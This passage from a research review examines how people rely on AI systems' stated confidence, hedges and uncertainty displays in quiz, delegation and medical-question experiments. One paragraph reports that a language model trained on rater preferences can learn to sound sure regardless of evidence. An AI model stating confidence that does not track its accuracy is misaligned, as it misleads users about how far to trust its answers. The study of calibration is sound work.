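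Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. Teams gained 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting could have added.

However, only 9% of mutings came at the ideal moment, while 73% came later. The researchers identified that moment knowing how the AI would do on every later question, but teams had to see some mistakes before they had a reason to mute it. Some of the delay was therefore unavoidable and doesn't show that teams trusted the AI too much.

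The other 18% of mutings came early, by 9.8 questions on average. Gor and colleagues conclude that teams more often trusted an AI for too long than gave up on it too soon, but made larger errors when they gave up too soon. They also say that the average muting came 3.4 questions early, which doesn't fit their other figures. Averaged over all mutings, the early ones would account for only 1.8 questions, and the late ones would bring the average closer to zero.

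An accurate self-assessment might reduce the delay, because a team would have it before the AI's first mistake. These matches can't show whether players would have believed one, but players could learn from an AI's record. Before each round, teams took turns choosing their AIs and tended to choose the better performers first. The order correlated with the AIs' total points at 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online. Each tournament had only eight AIs, so the online correlation could be due to chance.

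### The same players choosing between answers

After winning a question, a team got a bonus question in three parts. The human players agreed on a first answer to each part, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, and picking the better AI on every question would have given the right answer 77.6% of the time.

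The paper's title comes from a team that liked to say "AI, take the wheel" when it adopted an AI's answer. When players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted one of the AIs' answers 96.3% of the time. Players gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a right one in 3.9%.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what players mentioned when they revised an answer.

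| What players mentioned | Share of revisions | Right when followed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the AIs | 54.8% | 100% |
| Their own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% | – |
| Confidence scores | 2.2% | 52.3% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% | – |

Players had good reason to ignore the confidence scores. Different people had built the AIs, so a score of 90% could mean something different for each. In one case, an AI was 93% confident that the answer was carbon, while another was 87% confident in the correct answer, nitrogen. Players could see whether two AIs agreed without comparing their confidence scales.

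At most about 32 decisions can have involved a mention of confidence, and no count that small gives an accuracy of exactly 52.3%, so the figure probably describes how often confidence would have picked the right answer when humans and AIs disagreed. The perfect result for agreement can't apply to every case, because Gor and colleagues also found that teams sometimes dropped a right answer when both AIs gave the same wrong one.

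The researchers did not vary the AIs' confidence, so a confident AI may also have given better explanations or had easier questions. Players may also not have said aloud everything that influenced them. A player who said "they both agree" may have noticed two high scores as well. The 2.2% therefore shows that players seldom discussed confidence, but confidence may have influenced them more often than they mentioned it.

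### Beliefs in place of a self-assessment

Without a forecast, people have to estimate for themselves how well an AI will do. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how such estimates affect delegation. This is the experiment behind the 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate*. The 240 participants each did ten rounds of checking grammar, ten of planning travel and ten of answering questions about pictures, with a simulated AI that was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. In each round, before seeing the AI's answer, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then learned the right answer and updated their estimates of the AI's accuracy and their own.

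People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would do so 68% of the time if their belief in the AI's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. If their self-confidence rose by the same amount instead, they would delegate 35% of the time.

Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the dominant influence on delegation, but its effect (1.92) and the effect of people's belief in themselves (−1.54) are too close in size to rank with any certainty, since each has a standard error above 0.3. The effects would be equal and opposite if people simply compared the AI's chances with their own, and the results are compatible with that. But people responded much less sharply than an ideal decision-maker, who would always delegate when the AI seemed better and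 never when it seemed worse. The experiment also didn't assign beliefs at random, so something else may have affected both belief and delegation.

These beliefs depended only partly on the task at hand. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate on the next, unrelated task. Someone who had just finished the picture questions would therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy on grammar. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation also went with an initial estimate 8 points higher. Once people saw results, they corrected their estimates only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. A self-assessment specific to each task could have corrected these expectations from the start, but the simulated AI gave none.

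Wheeler and colleagues found a similar role for general beliefs outside the laboratory. They asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks, from booking travel to managing money, they would hand over to an AI agent. People wanted to hand over more if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. When people described how the AI should work, 8.8% of their answers included a request to keep review or final approval, and 3.3% included a request for sources, reasons or confirmation that the agent had done the job. The tasks were hypothetical and the survey included no self-assessments, so it can't show whether a forecast from the agent would have changed anyone's mind.

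### Asking a language model how well it will do

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people asked a language model how well it would do a task and then decided whether to hand the task over. Wheeler and colleagues cite a related study in which 248 people used a language-model agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and people's involvement in carrying it out affected both their trust and the results. Because people could inspect the plan, the study falls somewhere between adoption and delegation.

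The robot experiments show that a one-line forecast can change how much control people give up when they know little else about the task. A chatbot's forecast can probably do the same. But the robot's informed forecasts were based on 100 rehearsals of the task, and participants had learned what the five labels meant and taken a short test before they began. A chatbot usually hasn't tried a task before saying it can do it well, and its words have no fixed scale. Its forecasts are therefore likely to be less accurate, and people may discount them for that reason or follow them anyway.

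The quiz matches show that experts judge an AI by its results when they can watch it succeed or fail. A self-assessment may therefore matter most before people have seen any results. In adoption, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an observed record affected people's decisions much more than confidence scores did. We don't yet know whether the same holds in delegation. In the grid experiment, Conlon and colleagues independently varied the robot's reports and how well it drove, which determined the record people saw. However, they published no comparison of how much the reports and the record each affected who drove. Sheidlower and colleagues independently varied a household robot's own estimate and its record on a similar task. Only the estimate improved people's predictions, but nobody had to decide whether to hand over the task.

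The robot and quiz tasks also had clear results within minutes. Someone who asks an AI agent to write software or review a contract may not find out for months whether the work was sound. They would have little track record to judge the agent by, so its own forecast, even an inaccurate one, could influence them more than the quiz results suggest.

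## Whether people treat stated confidence as evidence or as reassurance

In Conlon and colleagues' robot experiment, people seem to have followed random reports about as closely as informed ones. They may have taken each report as evidence about the drive ahead, not knowing that some were random. Or any favorable report may have made them comfortable enough to let the robot drive. Both explanations fit what people did when the label was "good". They differ on what people would do once they had seen how good the reports were, how they would react to low confidence, and which answers they would check.

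### How to tell evidence from reassurance

If people treat an AI system's stated confidence as evidence, the weight they give it should depend on how informative it has proved. Someone who has seen a system be wrong as often when it was "sure" as when it was "unsure" should start to ignore its stated confidence. If stated confidence only reassures people, it should influence them just as much when it is uninformative. Showing people random statements of confidence isn't enough to distinguish these two possibilities, because people who never learn which answers were right can't discover that the statements are random. They take the statements at face value, so they use them as evidence without having tested whether they are informative.

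Evidential use also predicts that low confidence lowers reliance as readily as high confidence raises it. Suppose a person would give an unlabeled answer a chance *p* of being right, and expects the system to label a share *q* of its answers "high" and the rest "low". Her estimates for the two labels then have to average out to the original one:

$$p = q\,p_{\text{high}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{low}}$$

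If a user gives unlabeled answers a 70% chance of being correct and expects 80% of the confidence labels to be "high", raising her estimate to 75% for "high" answers commits her to 50% for "low" ones. The rarer label has to change her estimate more because the average must stay at 70%. If she trusts answers with either label more than unlabeled ones, she is treating the labels as reassurance. This test applies to her beliefs, but her reliance can change unevenly for other reasons. For instance, she may already accept nearly every unlabeled answer and have little room to accept more.

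Which answers people check also helps show whether they treat stated confidence as evidence or as reassurance. Someone who treats it as evidence should check the answers given with the least confidence, since checking is most useful where an error is likely. She may check less overall, because she can skip the answers given with high confidence. Checking less is therefore a sign of reassurance only if she also fails to check the low-confidence answers, or if the stated confidence doesn't distinguish answers that are likely to be wrong from those that are likely to be right.

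### Doubt about the answer, the step or the word

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether the effect of displaying uncertainty depends on which part of an answer it refers to. Their 192 participants, nearly all university graduates without medical training, each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone read the same GPT-4o mini answers, half of them wrong, and could open the links in an answer or search the web in a built-in panel.

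One group of 48 saw only the text. A second group also saw a red bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer as a percentage. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with lines joining the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with deeper shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

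| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in their own answers (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
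| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

Shading the words raised agreement by 5.6 points overall, with almost the same increase for right answers (5.9 points) as for wrong ones (5.6). If people had used the shading as good evidence, the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones would have widened. The gap was 31 points both without a display and with shaded words, 30 with the diagram and about 22 with the bar, and these differences could be due to chance. None of the displays reliably changed accuracy.

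The problem may lie as much with the scores as with the readers. The researchers note that such scores are often overconfident, but they left them unadjusted to test what current systems would show. Word probabilities also depend heavily on how predictable the phrasing is, so a fluent wrong answer can contain very little red. Still, the shading indicated doubt, so people who took it at face value should have agreed with the AI less. They agreed more, which is one of the clearest signs of reassurance in these experiments.

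The diagram instead reduced how often people checked the answers. The paper reports that link clicking fell from 55.7% without a display to 31.8% with the diagram, and web searches fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. The link figures are probably average clicks per question (0.56 and 0.32) rather than shares of questions. Elsewhere the paper puts link clicking in the diagram group at 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which average about 16%, not 31.8%. One margin of error for link clicks also runs from 67% to 103%, and a share can't exceed 100%. On either reading, people clicked links about 43% less with the diagram.

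Twelve people in the diagram group did not verify the answers, compared with five in the bar group and four in the shaded-words group. One wrote that the AI tool had summarized "all key information". The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal check in place of an external one.

Yet the diagram did not reassure people, who were less confident in their own answers than those who saw no display, even though they checked less. They also checked more often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%), as we would expect if the percentages were guiding them. In the groups with no display or shaded words, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. But nobody saw the diagram without its percentages, so the arguments in it, rather than the stated doubt, may have kept people from using the links.

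Some of the paper's averages conflict, and one conflict affects the balance test. In the table above, confidence in the AI's answers was about the same with and without a display, as the balance rule requires. A later exploratory analysis gives 3.24 without a display and 3.52 with the diagram, which would mean the diagram raised confidence. The separate ratings for right and wrong answers average 3.50 and 3.44, so the table's figures are probably correct.

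The paper also gives two figures for how often people without a display agreed with wrong answers, 51.7% and 47.2%. Only 51.7% is consistent with that group's overall agreement and accuracy. If 47.2% were correct, shaded words would have increased agreement with wrong answers about twice as much as the table suggests.

None of the main effects is secure on its own. The researchers compared each of three displays with no display on ten measures per question, and one or two of those thirty comparisons would normally reach significance by chance. At least six did, so some of the effects are probably real.

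### Hedges that send people to the sources

A plain hedge made people check answers more often in a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. They gave people obscure trivia questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others.

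Only six people took part, and the figures for what they did next are inconsistent. The published rates imply that people who didn't open the source adopted about 62% of answers when it was relevant and nearly 100% when it was irrelevant, although they couldn't have known which it was without looking. The 40-point difference in checking is at least consistent with the number of sources people opened, and it agrees with Kim and colleagues' much larger experiment, in which people reported more web searches after a hedge.

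Hedges and diagrams may affect checking differently because a diagram gives people something to study instead of the source, while a hedge gives them nothing more to read. In Sohn and colleagues' study, the hedge also appeared on only half the answers, which gave people a reason to check those answers and not the others. The presence of a diagram can't single out an answer when every answer has one.

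In ordinary use, people also question chatbots more after hedged answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which someone replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted the replies into accepting, checking ("Are you sure?") and challenging ("The notice says Monday"). People checked or challenged 28.7% of the time. Both responses were more common after hedged answers, and the balance shifted slightly towards checking. The hedges may not have caused this, since chatbots probably hedge more on questions that already make people doubtful. The records also don't show whether anyone opened a source, and asking "Are you sure?" only requests another statement from the same system about itself.

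People may also want to check the doubtful parts of an answer but be unable to. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out questionable passages in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do about each. Eighteen people, who could do only a limited amount of checking, used both this tool and a display with only confidence cues. They directed their effort better with the tool. So when people check the wrong passages under an ordinary confidence display, complacency isn't always the reason.

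### The confidence heuristic

People's habits with confident machines probably come from their habits with confident people. Psychologists call the main one the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other agreed on whether each stock was likely to rise but was overconfident, for example saying 80% where the first said 65%.

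The two advisers were therefore right equally often, but students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They thought that adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls. Deference to confidence may not fully explain this preference. When a stock does rise, a forecast of 80% looks closer to the truth than one of 65%, so someone who judges forecasts one at a time will see the overconfident adviser do better most of the time.

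The heuristic can serve people well. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), pairs of students tried to identify the same target. One student had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and neither could see the other's. Each earned 40p if both chose the right target, 20p if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. When 56 students matched faces, the student with strong evidence prevailed on 61% of trials and the one with weak evidence on 32%. When 82 students matched shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%.

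Students with strong evidence were also more confident, but the researchers varied only the evidence. Partners could have responded to descriptions of the evidence, or to who spoke first, rather than to confidence. In the face task, pairs settled on the first answer anyone suggested about two and a half times as often as they settled on a different one.

Pulford and colleagues stress that the heuristic depends on two conditions. The speaker's confidence has to follow what the speaker knows, and both people have to want the same outcome. Their example is a used-car dealer whose confident promise that a car will last five more years won't persuade many customers. Many AI models don't meet the first condition, because their stated confidence is only loosely related to whether they are right, though a chatbot with nothing to sell may seem to meet the second, as the partner in the experiment did.

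*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who tend to reflect rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers whose confidence varied from one forecast to the next also seemed more expert, even if their average confidence was lower. An AI system could therefore seem more expert by hedging some of its answers, whether or not those were the answers most likely to be wrong. Hedging can also reassure people. One respondent in Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

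### Why a sincere adviser's confidence can be uninformative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener can't verify it. "I'm 95% sure" is cheap talk until someone finds out how often the speaker is right. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. But advisers often want to appear competent, and *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that this desire is enough to make them hold back some of what they know, even if listeners later learn whether they were right.

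Suppose, for example, that it rains on 80% of days, and a forecaster has private information about tomorrow. Half of all forecasters are good, meaning their information is right 90% of the time. The other half have information that is right only 50% of the time, and she doesn't know which group she is in. One evening her information points to a dry day. Since such information is right only 70% of the time on average, the chance of rain is still 63%.

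If listeners assume that forecasters report what their information shows, a correct forecast raises their estimate of the chance that she is a good forecaster from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%. When the chance of rain is 63%, she can expect their estimate to end up at 47% if she forecasts rain and 34% if she forecasts a dry day. So she forecasts rain, which is also her honest best guess. If her information had pointed to rain, the chance of rain would have been 90% and she would have made the same forecast. Listeners therefore can't tell from her forecast whether the chance is 63% or 90%, even though she hasn't lied.

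Zhou and colleagues found that raters and a reward model preferred plain answers to hedged ones. A language model trained on such preferences can learn to sound sure whatever the evidence, even if it has no ambition. Even a sincere adviser with no incentive at all may be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, because it judges each answer with the same knowledge that produced it. People then can't use its confidence to tell which answers are right.

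In the second study by Sah and colleagues, described earlier, an adviser's confidence moved people's estimates of strangers' weights only when they had no free feedback. Their first study tested whether the effect of feedback lasts. In it, 184 people got advice on five photographs and learned the true weight after each estimate. They then got advice on five more, with no stated confidence and no feedback. People moved 84% of the way towards the new advice if their adviser had been accurate, compared with 54% if the adviser had been inaccurate. The adviser's earlier confidence made no detectable difference.

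People who got no feedback followed confident, accurate advisers about as closely as people who could see that the advice was right, even though they rated those advisers as less credible. They moved 89% of the way towards the advice, compared with 84% for people with feedback, but rated the advisers' credibility at 3.54 out of 5, compared with 4.41. In a study that used only a questionnaire, they would have seemed to be reserving judgment.

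In the version where people had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, those who never did so moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards unsure ones. Those who did so at least once moved 67% and 68% of the way, respectively. People chose whether to get feedback, so those who got it may have been less impressed by confidence from the start.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

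In most experiments, admitting doubt has not damaged trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without a statement of uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found none individually. The overall result was the same in the seven studies without major methodological flaws. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), a similar analysis of 43 articles, found very small effects on credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised it by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12.

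These results apply only partly to AI. They concern communicating uncertain evidence in general, and most of the studies that Dries and colleagues combined used hypothetical situations with no real communicator. A chatbot also answers the same person many times, so the effect of its hedges could grow or fade over time.

The analysis also measured trust in the source, which can stay the same while reliance changes. A person can trust a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain and still not plan a picnic around the forecast. If people treat stated confidence as evidence, they would rely less on a doubtful claim without losing trust in its source. Trust would also stay the same if nobody noticed the statement of uncertainty, so the 23 null results can't distinguish between these two explanations. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered agreement but hardly changed ratings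 of the system's competence and integrity, although people did become less willing to use the system again.

### The case for each reading

Several earlier results suggest that people treat stated confidence as evidence. When people learned after every answer whether an AI had been right, they corrected for confidence that was too high or too low. In Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment, errors in either direction had roughly symmetrical effects. Scores that were ten points too low reduced switching by 16.5 points, and scores that were ten points too high increased it by 12.6. Random hedges led people to search more, whereas they would have searched less if the mere presence of a statement had reassured them.

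Low confidence can affect people more than high confidence does. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) found that in breast cancer diagnosis, low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and made people take longer over a diagnosis, while high confidence raised trust only slightly. In the capital-cities game, too, people relied much less on answers that opened with a hedge, but no more on answers that opened confidently than on plain ones. People seem to treat an unhedged answer as already confident, so adding "I'm sure" makes little difference.

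Other results suggest that people treat stated confidence as reassurance. Labels that carried almost no information still strongly affected whether people accepted right answers. Longer explanations raised readers' estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Clinicians were more confident in their own diagnoses when they could see an AI's certainty, whether or not the AI was certain. If they had treated that certainty as evidence, their confidence should have risen in some cases and fallen in others, unless the display also improved their diagnoses.

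In the fact-checking experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their own decisions followed the AI's certainty more closely than its correctness. Their confidence was only 0.14 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong, just over half the effect of high certainty.

These results fit a mixed reading better than either reading alone, one in which people begin by taking stated confidence at face value and start to treat it as evidence only if feedback shows them how informative it is. This would explain the results with mismatched labels and random robot reports, since people had little chance to discover that the statements were uninformative. Participants in *Learning to Trust* also responded to the AI's scores before they knew anything about its record.

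People seem to approach an AI's advice in the same way. Jones and colleagues expected that students might gradually come to trust a helpful assistant, but reliance was high in the early rounds and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, people followed advice from a language model 83% of the time and advice from another person 65% of the time. Both results suggest that people trust an AI at first and lose some of that trust later, though neither result involves stated confidence.

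The mixed reading doesn't easily explain why some people get feedback and still don't adjust. When high confidence signalled wrong answers, many participants never learned to use it well. Stanciu and Fiser's participants learned which adviser was more accurate but not whose confidence they needed to correct for. People may therefore need feedback to use confidence as evidence, but feedback may not be enough, particularly when they have to learn about a system's confidence separately from its accuracy.

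Shaded words and long explanations are a more serious problem for the mixed reading, because their effects can't be explained by people taking a statement at face value. Shading marks doubt, yet it raised agreement, and a longer explanation states no extra confidence. Reassurance explains both effects better. The mixed reading works best for a single explicit statement, such as a hedge, a label or a percentage, and less well for displays that surround an answer with detail.

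To test this directly, researchers could give some people a system's real confidence scores and others the same scores in shuffled order, tell half of each group which answers were right, and let everyone check answers at a small cost. If the mixed reading is right, people without feedback would respond to shuffled scores as strongly as to real ones, while people with feedback would gradually stop responding to the shuffled ones. If confidence only reassures, people would keep responding to the shuffled scores with or without feedback.
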